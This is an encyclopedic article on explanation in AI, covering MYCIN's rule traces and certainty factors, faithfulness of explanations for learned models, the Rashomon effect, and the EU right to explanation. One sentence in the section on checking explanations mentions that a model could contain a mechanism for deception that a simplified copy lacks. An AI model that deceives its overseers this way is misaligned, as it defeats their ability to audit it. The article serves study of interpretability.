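# Explanation in expert systems and machine learning

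## Expert systems, learned models and three kinds of explanation

Explanation, in artificial intelligence, means giving people an account of why a program produced a particular output. Researchers have studied it for about fifty years in two very different kinds of program, expert systems and learned models. An expert system gives advice by applying hand-written knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. Expert systems flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, and many had an explanation facility, a component that answered users' questions about the program's knowledge and reasoning. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data rather than on hand-written rules. Most of today's prominent AI systems, including large language models, are learned models.

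The standard example of an expert system is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s to advise physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. Much of the vocabulary for discussing explanation comes from that project.

### The parts of an expert system

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds what human experts have told the builders about a subject. In MYCIN, this is mostly rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the general procedure that applies the rules. The program also needs the facts of the case, which change with every consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) separates the static knowledge in the rules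 from this dynamic knowledge, which consists of the facts a user types in and the deductions the program makes from them.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical rule: if an organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had 200 such rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The rule doesn't specify when to apply it, because the inference engine handles that. The physicians on the project could therefore read and criticise the rules without knowing how the rest of the program worked, and the explanation facility could print them as answers.

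### Backward chaining

MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining, which starts from a question and searches for facts that would settle it. An invented program for diagnosing cars, with two rules, is enough to show the method:

- Rule 1: If the engine was short of fuel, then the fuel filter is clogged.
- Rule 2: If the engine spluttered before it stopped, then it was short of fuel.

The procedure, which UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* sets out as a short algorithm, checks the facts of the case, then tries the rules, and turns to the user only when both fail. For the car it runs as follows:

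1. The goal is to find out whether the filter is clogged. The facts of the case do not settle this, but Rule 1 has a conclusion about the filter.
2. The condition of Rule 1 becomes a new goal: was the engine short of fuel? The facts do not settle this either, but Rule 2 has a conclusion about it.
3. The condition of Rule 2 becomes the next goal: did the engine splutter? No rule has a conclusion about spluttering, so the program puts the question to the user.
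4. The user answers yes. Rule 2 now yields a fuel shortage, and Rule 1 yields a clogged filter.

Forward chaining uses the same rules in the other direction. It starts from the known fact that the engine spluttered and derives whatever follows. Both methods are equally valid logically, but backward chaining also helps with explanation. Every question the program asks comes from a rule, so it can always display that rule if the user wants to know the reason for the question.

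### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold without exception, so MYCIN gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from -1 (surely false) to 1 (surely true). Zero means either no evidence or equal evidence for and against the conclusion.

A MYCIN rule's certainty factor gave the strength of its conclusion when its conditions were certain. When they were not, MYCIN multiplied the certainty factor by the certainty of the weakest condition. One of Shortliffe's examples has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and a certainty factor of 0.8, so the conclusion's certainty is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or less, MYCIN treated it as false and did not apply the rule.

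Several rules may support the same conclusion. For two positive certainty factors, a and b, the combining rule is:

CF = a + b(1 − a)

If a second rule adds support of 0.5 to the 0.48 above, the result is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The second rule adds half of the 0.52 that separates 0.48 from certainty. The order of the two rules makes no difference. Two negative factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed.

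Conflicting evidence caused more trouble, as MYCIN's builders recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Their original method subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then pull it down to 0.199, just under the threshold. From about 1977 the program instead divided the sum of the two factors by one minus the smaller of their absolute values, which leaves the same conclusion above 0.99.

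The combined strength also rises quickly as rules are added. Ten rules with a strength of only 0.2 each give 0.89, and the formula makes no allowance for rules that restate the same finding. The builders acknowledged this limitation but said it never became a serious problem for infectious diseases.

A certainty factor is not a probability, although it looks like one. Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors*, showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine certainty factors. He proposed a new definition based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if false. Experts also sometimes raised a certainty factor because an infection was dangerous to miss. For example, MYCIN's rule for burned patients favours *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive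 and drug-resistant bacterium, over other organisms that can also infect burns. A physician who sees the number in an explanation cannot tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects caution.

### A learned model

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. A small invented one could do the same job as the two car rules, using three inputs: whether the engine spluttered (s, 1 for yes and 0 for no), the years since the last filter change (y), and whether the battery light was on (b, again 1 or 0). It first computes a score,

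z = −2.4 + 0.3s + 0.8y − 1.5b

and then converts the score into a probability that the filter is clogged, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a car that spluttered, with a four-year-old filter and no battery light, z is 1.1 and p is about 0.75.

A training procedure, rather than a mechanic, set the four numbers in the score. It started from arbitrary values and adjusted them until the outputs matched the records of past repairs as closely as possible. The number 0.8 summarises a pattern in those records, and it has no written reason attached that an explanation facility could print. With three inputs, a person can still work through the arithmetic, but large neural networks spread their processing over so many parameters that researchers commonly describe them as black boxes. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) note in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations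 of such systems often rely on a second, simpler model that imitates the original.

### Trace, justification and strategic explanation

If the car program displays the question "Did the engine splutter before it stopped?" and the user replies "Why?", there are at least three reasonable answers. In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) reviewed the explanation facilities of the time, sorted them into three categories and illustrated them with a car that had a clogged fuel filter. The table adapts his answers to the two rules above.

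| Kind of explanation | Answer to "why?" | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Spluttering would mean that the engine was short of fuel (Rule 2), and a fuel shortage would mean a clogged filter (Rule 1). | The rules, and a record of which ones are in use |
| Justification | A clogged filter lets too little petrol reach the carburettor, so the engine runs unevenly and then stops. | A causal account of how engines work |
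| Strategic explanation | Three systems could be at fault. The fuel system comes first because the symptoms make a fuel problem likely. | An explicit plan for ordering the work |

A trace lists the rules the program used. A justification explains why a rule is sensible (Southwick's term is "deep explanation"), and a strategic explanation gives the plan by which the program chose what to consider or ask next. The trace is by far the easiest to produce, since everything in it already exists once the program has run. The other two require knowledge that an expert system can work without. For example, the two car rules would give the same diagnosis even if nobody had recorded how a carburettor works.

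The distinction grew out of an attempt to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that the rules recorded neither the medical reasons behind them nor the diagnostic approach of the experts who wrote them. MYCIN could answer "why?" only in terms of its rules and goals.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The trace and the strategic explanation describe the program, whereas the justification describes engines. A statement about engines can be true even if the program did not use it to produce the diagnosis.

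Current research on learned models distinguishes faithful explanations, which describe the process that produced the output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. A rule trace is faithful more or less by construction, because the program records its steps as it takes them, but it may not be very plausible. Southwick points out that many expert systems contained extra rules for bookkeeping or efficiency, and these appeared in the explanations along with the real expertise.

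The three-input model shows the opposite failure. Most mechanics would accept the explanation that the model suspects the filter "because the engine spluttered". Yet without the spluttering, the probability would have been 0.69 instead of 0.75, while with the spluttering and a brand-new filter it would have been 0.11. The result depended almost entirely on the filter's age, which the explanation leaves out. This risk is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, because nothing guarantees that the method has captured the model's actual computation.

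### Five purposes, and a conflict among them

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule under consideration, and the group then realised that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders later listed five overlapping reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion.

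Understanding came first because both builders and users need to know what is in the knowledge base to maintain it and use it well. Debugging mattered because the builders added rules a few at a time and had to watch the effects. Education mattered partly for commercial reasons, since people who learn something from a program are likely to use it again. Acceptance meant convincing prospective users and managers that the program's conclusions were reasonable. Their survey of 200 physicians gave some evidence of its importance, since good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, cite a similar ranking of fifteen desired abilities, in which never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth.

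Persuasion concerns individual recommendations. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand a recommendation and sometimes need persuading that it is right. The builders thought persuasion required the same view of the program's reasoning as the other purposes did.

That is true as long as the advice is good. When the advice is wrong, an explanation meant for debugging helps the user find the mistake, while one meant to persuade makes it harder to notice. Southwick saw this danger and proposed a stricter standard, under which an effective explanation must enable the user to act on the conclusion or refute it, not merely leave the user content.

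Measures of acceptance cannot show whether an explanation helps users judge a system or only persuades them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of an expert system. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes more than other types of explanation did. Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where nobody can readily check whether the advice is correct. Misplaced acceptance is also hardest to notice in those fields. Confalonieri and colleagues observe that companies may want persuasive explanations for product recommendations because these raise the chance of a purchase. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a program that cites the eminence of the physicians who contributed to it. This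 may win users over, but it does not help them judge where the program is weak.

### From the early 1970s to the present

- 1970: Jaime Carbonell publishes SCHOLAR, a program that answers questions about the geography of South America. It becomes the MYCIN group's working model of an interactive system.
- 1973: The first journal article on MYCIN includes its command for displaying the current rule. In the same year Anthony Gorry of MIT argues that a medical program must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand, an essay that MYCIN's builders later credited with great influence on their work.
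- 1973–1975: Randall Davis expands the single command into the "why" and "how" questions that many commercial expert systems went on to copy.
- Early 1980s: William Swartout's XPLAIN records the reasons behind a program's rules, and Clancey's NEOMYCIN represents its diagnostic strategy explicitly.
- Mid-1980s: A second generation of systems begins to take account of the user's knowledge and goals, in the periodisation of Mueller and colleagues.
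- Early 1990s to early 2010s: Interest fades along with expert systems. Mueller and colleagues call these years the "Explainability Winter", although some work continues on probabilistic systems and tutoring programs.
- Mid-2010s: The success of neural networks revives the subject under the name of explainable AI. The European Union adopts its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe two of the best-known methods of the period. LIME approximates a model around a single case with a simple linear one, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs.
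- 2020s: Large language models begin to write out a chain of thought, their reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. Users can read it much as they once read a rule trace, but it does not come with the same assurance of being faithful.

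## Why explaining a learned model remains unsolved

A learned model has no rules to display as a trace, and researchers have not settled on a substitute. They face four difficulties: nobody wrote the model's parameters, equally accurate models can yield different explanations, researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare a candidate with, and the field has no agreed definition of an explanation.

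### Parameters without an author

Clancey found that MYCIN's rules left out the medical reasons for them, but the physicians who wrote the rules still knew those reasons. A learned parameter has no author who knows the reason for its value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, states that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

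*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated those patients less aggressively and put them in danger. A physician writing such a rule by hand would have had to think of a reason for it, whereas the model's parameter recorded only the association.

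Even the sign of a parameter can depend on which other inputs the model uses. In another of Lipton's examples, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

The values inside a neural network also have no names, so researchers have to work out what, if anything, each one represents. MYCIN's conditions, by contrast, were written in terms physicians already used, such as "gram-positive". Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several concepts at once, so no single word describes them.

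### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose a delivery company trains a simple model to score how badly a van needs a new fuel filter. The inputs are the years since the last filter change (y) and the distance driven since then, in units of 10,000 km (d). Every van covers exactly 10,000 km a year, so the two inputs are always equal in the training data. The score is w₁y + w₂d, and the table shows three possible pairs of weights.

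| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Van with 4 years and 40,000 km | Van stored unused for 4 years | Reason for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | The filter's age |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | The distance driven |
| (½, ½) | 4 | 2 | Both equally |

On the company's own records, the score is always (w₁ + w₂)y, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. More records from the same fleet would not show which pair is right. The weights the model ends up with depend on their starting values. In the simplest version of gradient descent, the usual training method, the weights on two identical inputs receive the same adjustment at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If the starting values are random, the reason for the score is random too. Each of the three explanations is still faithful to its own model.

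Different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one found. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of that set.

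In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often the reasons differ in practice, using 24 datasets and five kinds of model. Four of these combine many decision trees, and the fifth is logistic regression, which has the same form as the three-input car model. For cases where all five models made the same prediction, Thackshanaramana ranked each model's inputs by their SHAP scores and compared the rankings in pairs. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

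The differences affected the most important inputs. On census income data, one tree-based model relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore raise a concern about only one model, even where both made the same prediction. On records of American defendants, the main reason for a high-risk rating was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

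These figures probably overstate the disagreement between truly equivalent models. The models had to agree only on a yes-or-no prediction for the selected cases, and logistic regression was somewhat less accurate overall (79% against about 82%). Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model, citing a test in which two models built with the same tree-based method, XGBoost, agreed perfectly despite different random seeds. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the test may have compared two identical models. Neural networks disagreed substantially with one another in 34.4% of comparisons, so the type of model cannot be the only cause.

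Different reasons can also lead to different behaviour later, as with the stored van. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports on programs that choose a series of actions. A formal check confirmed that they behaved identically in their original environment, although their feature attributions differed. When the environment changed, their behaviour diverged.

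### No known answer to check against

The problem remains even if we fix one model. The three-input car model is simple enough to check by hand, but nobody has a list of the true reasons for the outputs of a large model trained on real data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* notes that established faithfulness tests typically need known true attributions, artificial data or a single model, which limits their use.

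Even a network small enough to search completely can have many incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates such as "and" and "or". They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total, and most of them were incompatible with one another.

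When the researchers repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had exactly one reading. Larger networks had more readings, though the number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Nobody knows whether the result holds for large language models. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any reading that works, but someone who wants to know how it actually computes XOR has no grounds for choosing among them.

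Researchers have devised numerical tests to replace a known answer, but the tests can conflict. Suppose another model for diagnosing cars gives a probability of 0.9 that the filter is clogged if the car both splutters and accelerates slowly. Otherwise, it gives 0.6 if the filter is old and 0.1 if it is not. For a car with all three problems, the model gives 0.9, and two one-line explanations are possible.

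| Explanation | Probability with this finding alone | Probability with this finding removed |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is old | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The car accelerates slowly | 0.1 | 0.6 |

One common test, sufficiency, measures how much the probability drops when only the finding cited in the explanation is kept. A smaller drop is better, so the old filter scores better, with a drop of 0.3 against 0.8 for slow acceleration. Another test, comprehensiveness, measures the drop when the cited finding is removed, and a larger drop is better. Slow acceleration scores better on this test, with a drop of 0.3 against none for the old filter.

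Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests and a third, which compares predicted with actual changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. In their view, "faithful" leaves open which claim an explanation makes about the model, which inputs to vary and how to combine the results, and those choices have to be justified by the setting. They don't single out one test as correct. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) reports similar disagreement over explanations in ordinary language, with two tests of faithfulness disagreeing on about 48% of language models' explanations for one set of questions.

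Studying a simpler copy of the model raises a similar doubt. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so the copy's mechanisms may differ from the original's. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the copy, the original may still have one.

### No agreed definition

In 2016 Lipton observed that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He argued that the term covered several ideas, which he divided into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that people understand how the training procedure behaves. A model may have one of these properties and lack another.

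Lipton pointed out that a rule-based system with enough rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a physician could read any one of MYCIN's rules, but working through almost 500 of them by hand would have been much harder.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Researchers, they wrote, largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evidence:

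- **Real users doing real tasks.** For example, an experiment might measure whether doctors make better diagnoses when they have the explanations.
- **People doing simplified tasks.** Volunteers might read an explanation and try to predict the model's output.
- **Numerical stand-ins, with no people involved.** An example is the number of inputs that a model uses. This is the cheapest kind of evidence, but it is only useful if earlier experiments have shown that the number matters to people.

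Researchers have since reached limited agreement. Shanklin and colleagues treat the basic meaning of faithfulness as agreed, but show that researchers disagree on how to measure it. Many researchers also support judging an explanation by its purpose and audience. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue that what makes an explanation good depends on the goal, the recipient and the context. Barez and colleagues still list the lack of standardised evaluation among the most pressing open problems in research on the internal workings of neural networks. The debate has become more precise, but developers can still choose the test on which their method does best.

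Martens and colleagues warn that much of what current methods offer as explanation may create an illusion of accountability and lead to worse decisions than no explanation at all. They identify seven faults: an explanation may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked, or it may reveal too much private or proprietary information. Explanations can be unstable even for a single model and case, since approximate SHAP scores computed with different random seeds may highlight different inputs.

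Cherry-picking is harder to detect because every statement may be true. In one example, a bank tells an applicant that she would have received a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and requested much less, but not that she would also have received it if she were a man.

Martens and colleagues also distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is about the program, from "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about the world. Applicants easily confuse these questions, which differ in the same way as a trace and a justification. If a model relies on indirect indicators, an accurate answer to the first question may tell the applicant nothing useful about the second.

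### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

A more radical view is that explanation fails because of what makes language models useful. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for this with a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume that a large language model can be fully explained.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
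3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. The historical record concerns hand-written expert systems. A rule set that matched a language model on every input would be just as capable as the model, so step 4 would be false of it. The record is good evidence that people could not write such rules from their own knowledge, but it does not show that no such rules exist.

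Cheng further supports that stronger claim by arguing that an expert's knowledge consists of variables that all depend on one another continuously, which separate if-then rules cannot express. His example is a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the previous cut. However, a language model runs on a digital computer, with numbers of limited precision and inputs of limited length, so an enormous table of if-then rules could in principle reproduce it. No person could read the whole table, so the argument depends on how many rules still count as "human-readable", and Cheng sets no limit.

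The steps also don't fully support the conclusion. At most, they would show that rules miss some of a model's abilities, not that they miss all the valuable ones. Arithmetic, for example, is useful and has short rules. Cheng cites a weaker result from 2025 that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This is easier to accept, but as he notes, it only establishes a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

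The definition in step 2 matters most because it treats explaining a system as replacing it, and few people ask for an explanation that could replace the system. The statement that the age of the filter raised the car's probability from 0.11 to 0.75 explains one result, though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Southwick's standard, that an explanation should let the user act on a conclusion or refute it, does not require a complete copy either. Cheng grants that local and approximate accounts have scientific and safety value. His argument therefore counts against a complete explanation but does not apply to the partial explanations that most users want.

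One can doubt the demand for explanation without claiming that explanation is impossible. In *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021) argue that rejecting every solution people cannot fully follow would waste much of what AI can do. They cite a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which was unintelligible at the time and was later called ingenious. But the result of a game eventually shows whether the program played well, whereas a person refused credit has no comparable way to find out whether the refusal was sound.

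### The legal duty to explain

European Union law gives people in that position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2021, Leventi-Peetz and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether this was a right to an explanation or only to information. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025, recognising "a genuine right to an explanation".

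The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy. It had told the customer her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later referred the case, there were clear signs that this information was wrong, because the score the agency had given her showed very good credit while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

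The agency lost in 2019 but disclosed nothing more, so the Vienna court asked what exactly it had to provide. An expert appointed by that court had recommended the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months. The Court of Justice set out different requirements:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.
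- Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
- A company that relies on trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule.

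The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out the complete rule set in Cheng's definition. The judgment concerns the system that the company used, so the company cannot defend itself by pointing to equally accurate alternatives.

A statement about different data is the most practical of these options, since anyone who can run the model can produce one, but there may be several to choose from. The three-input car model gave a probability of 0.75 for a car with a four-year-old filter and no battery light. The probability would have been 0.38 with a two-year-old filter, or 0.40 with the battery light on. Both statements are true, and either change would have reversed the diagnosis. The judgment does not specify which statement a company should give, so a company could still make the kind of selection that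 Martens and colleagues warn about.

American lenders have a related legal duty to send a notice with the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing those reasons with a variant of SHAP. The form and purpose of the notices justified some of the procedure's design choices, but the only support for others was the procedure's mathematical properties.

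## How MYCIN answered "why" and "how" with rule traces

MYCIN recorded its use of each rule during a consultation, and almost all its explanations came from this record and the rules themselves. Its builders therefore didn't have to choose a method for finding the reasons afterwards, as a bank does when it refuses credit because of a learned model.

Shortliffe's debugging command, RULE, at first printed the current rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. Showing the rule to physicians in English required a translator. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Davis then renamed the command WHY and let users repeat it to follow the reasoning up to the program's main goal. He also added HOW, which follows the reasoning in the other direction. This work became part of TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which ran alongside MYCIN. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based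 Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the finished design.

### Rules that a program can take apart

The translator depended on the strict format of the rules. Every MYCIN rule combined a few building blocks from a library of 60. Rule 009, for example, has two conditions and a conclusion:

| Part of Rule 009 in LISP | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The organism is gram-negative |
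| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The organism is round |
| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria* |

Each building block has a template that gives the role of every item in it. For CONCLUDE, the items are the object under discussion, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule. Each block also has an English phrase with blanks that the translator fills in. The programmers therefore had to describe 60 building blocks instead of several hundred rules. A new rule needed no description if it used only existing blocks.

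The templates also let the program search its rules. To find every rule that can identify an organism as *Neisseria*, it goes through its stored list of rules about identity and keeps those whose conclusion contains the value NEISSERIA.

### The history tree

While a consultation was running, MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each node in the tree is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism, together with the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried in pursuit of that goal. The entry for a rule shows whether it succeeded and, if it failed, which condition stopped it. A new goal produced by backward chaining goes one level below the goal that gave rise to it. *Methods for Generating Explanations* gives part of a typical tree:

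- Goal: the identity of organism 1. MYCIN asked question 7, then tried several rules, including Rule 009 (failed) and Rule 003 (succeeded).
  - Goal: its gram stain. MYCIN asked question 11. No rules apply.
  - Goal: its category, meaning the family of bacteria it belongs to. MYCIN tried Rule 037 (succeeded) and others.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN asked question 15. No rules apply.

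The tree records the reason for each event, while a plain log would list the same events only in order of time. For example, MYCIN asked question 15 because of Rule 037, and it tried Rule 037 because Rule 003 depended on the category.

### WHY goes up the tree and HOW goes down

A published dialogue begins at question 15, where MYCIN asks whether the infection is hospital-acquired. Before answering, the user enters four commands.

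1. The first WHY moves up one level, from the current goal to the organism's category. MYCIN spells out how it has interpreted the command, names the higher goal and prints Rule 037, which connects the two. It separates the conditions that already hold from the one still open. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.
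2. The second WHY moves up again, from the category to the identity. MYCIN prints Rule 003, which turns a family into a list of suspects. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, each member of the family with the same oxygen requirement as the organism is a candidate, with a strength of 0.9.
3. HOW 1.3 goes down instead. The number 1.3 is the label that MYCIN printed next to the condition "facultative". The answer is that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen).
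4. HOW 1.1 asks the same about the gram stain. There are no rules below this goal, so MYCIN replies "You said so" and cites question 11.

As the last answer shows, a user who keeps entering HOW commands eventually reaches either a fact that somebody typed in or a rule with no further conditions to examine. A physician who doubts the conclusion can check either one.

The 0.8 in the first answer is the strength of Rule 037, not the certainty of the rule's conclusion about this patient's organism. Because the evidence for "facultative" has a certainty of only 0.8, a definite "no" to question 15 would give that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Users could get both numbers from MYCIN, but they had to ask for one of them separately and do the multiplication themselves.

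*Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, has a version of the same dialogue with conflicting evidence. A second rule gives evidence of 0.2 that the organism is not facultative, and the answer to HOW lists both rules and a total of 0.6. The total comes from the subtraction that MYCIN used until about 1977, and the later formula would have given 0.75.

HOW also covers steps that the program has not yet taken. In another TEIRESIAS dialogue, a user asks how the program is deciding which organisms the treatment should cover. TEIRESIAS answers that Rule 095 is in use, Rule 162 has already contributed a conclusion and Rule 115 is still to come. To keep such lists short, it leaves out future rules if the facts of the case already contradict one of their conditions.

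### Taking several steps at once

Repeating WHY could be tedious, particularly when a rule only stated a definition. TEIRESIAS therefore accepted a number after the command. It assigned each rule a length of −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, and scaled the lengths so that the total distance to the top of the tree was 10. WHY 4 then covered about four-tenths of that distance in one answer.

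In the published example, the program prompts the user to say whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms. Three rules, with strengths of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, connect this question to the choice of organisms to treat. Their lengths, the negative natural logarithms of their strengths, are 0.105, 0 and 0.105, so the middle rule adds no length because it is certain. WHY 4 skips all three rules and shows only that the number of organisms matters for deciding which organisms to treat. If that is too abrupt, the EXPLAIN command fills in the missing steps.

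The formula borrows loosely from information theory, where a less probable message carries more information. *Explanation* concedes that the lengths have no formal justification, because certainty factors are not probabilities, and that they ignore what the user already knows. It defends them only as a way to get more or less detail.

### Why not streptococcus?

Physicians often want to know why a consultant has dismissed a diagnosis. MYCIN could answer this too, although no rule had fired to dismiss it. Suppose a user asks why the program ruled out streptococcus for organism 1:

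1. The program searches the conclusions of its rules for any that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. There is only one, Rule 033.
2. It looks for the reason that Rule 033 did not succeed in this consultation.
3. It reports that the second condition, a round organism, was already false, so MYCIN never tried the rule.

The words "never tried" refer to a shortcut called the preview mechanism, which van Melle describes in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Before working through a rule's conditions in order, MYCIN checked whether the facts already contradicted any of them. If so, it dropped the rule, which spared the user pointless questions about the earlier conditions.

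The user can then ask why the organism isn't round. MYCIN replies that the organism is definitely a rod, and that a value known with certainty rules out all other values.

This kind of answer identifies a failed condition, but it does not show that meeting the condition would have changed the diagnosis. MYCIN had not checked the rest of Rule 033, so a round organism might still have failed another condition for streptococcus.

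Rules can also go unused for reasons other than a false condition. Rule 178 could have shown that a blood culture came from a sterile source, but MYCIN had already established this with certainty. Rule 112 would have caused circular reasoning. To identify the organism, MYCIN was looking for an earlier organism that might be the same. This search depended on the oxygen requirement, which depended on the category, and Rule 112 could infer the category only from the identity. The program could print this whole circle on request.

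If a user mistakenly asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when it had, the program ignored the wording and explained how it had reached that conclusion.

### Finding a missing rule

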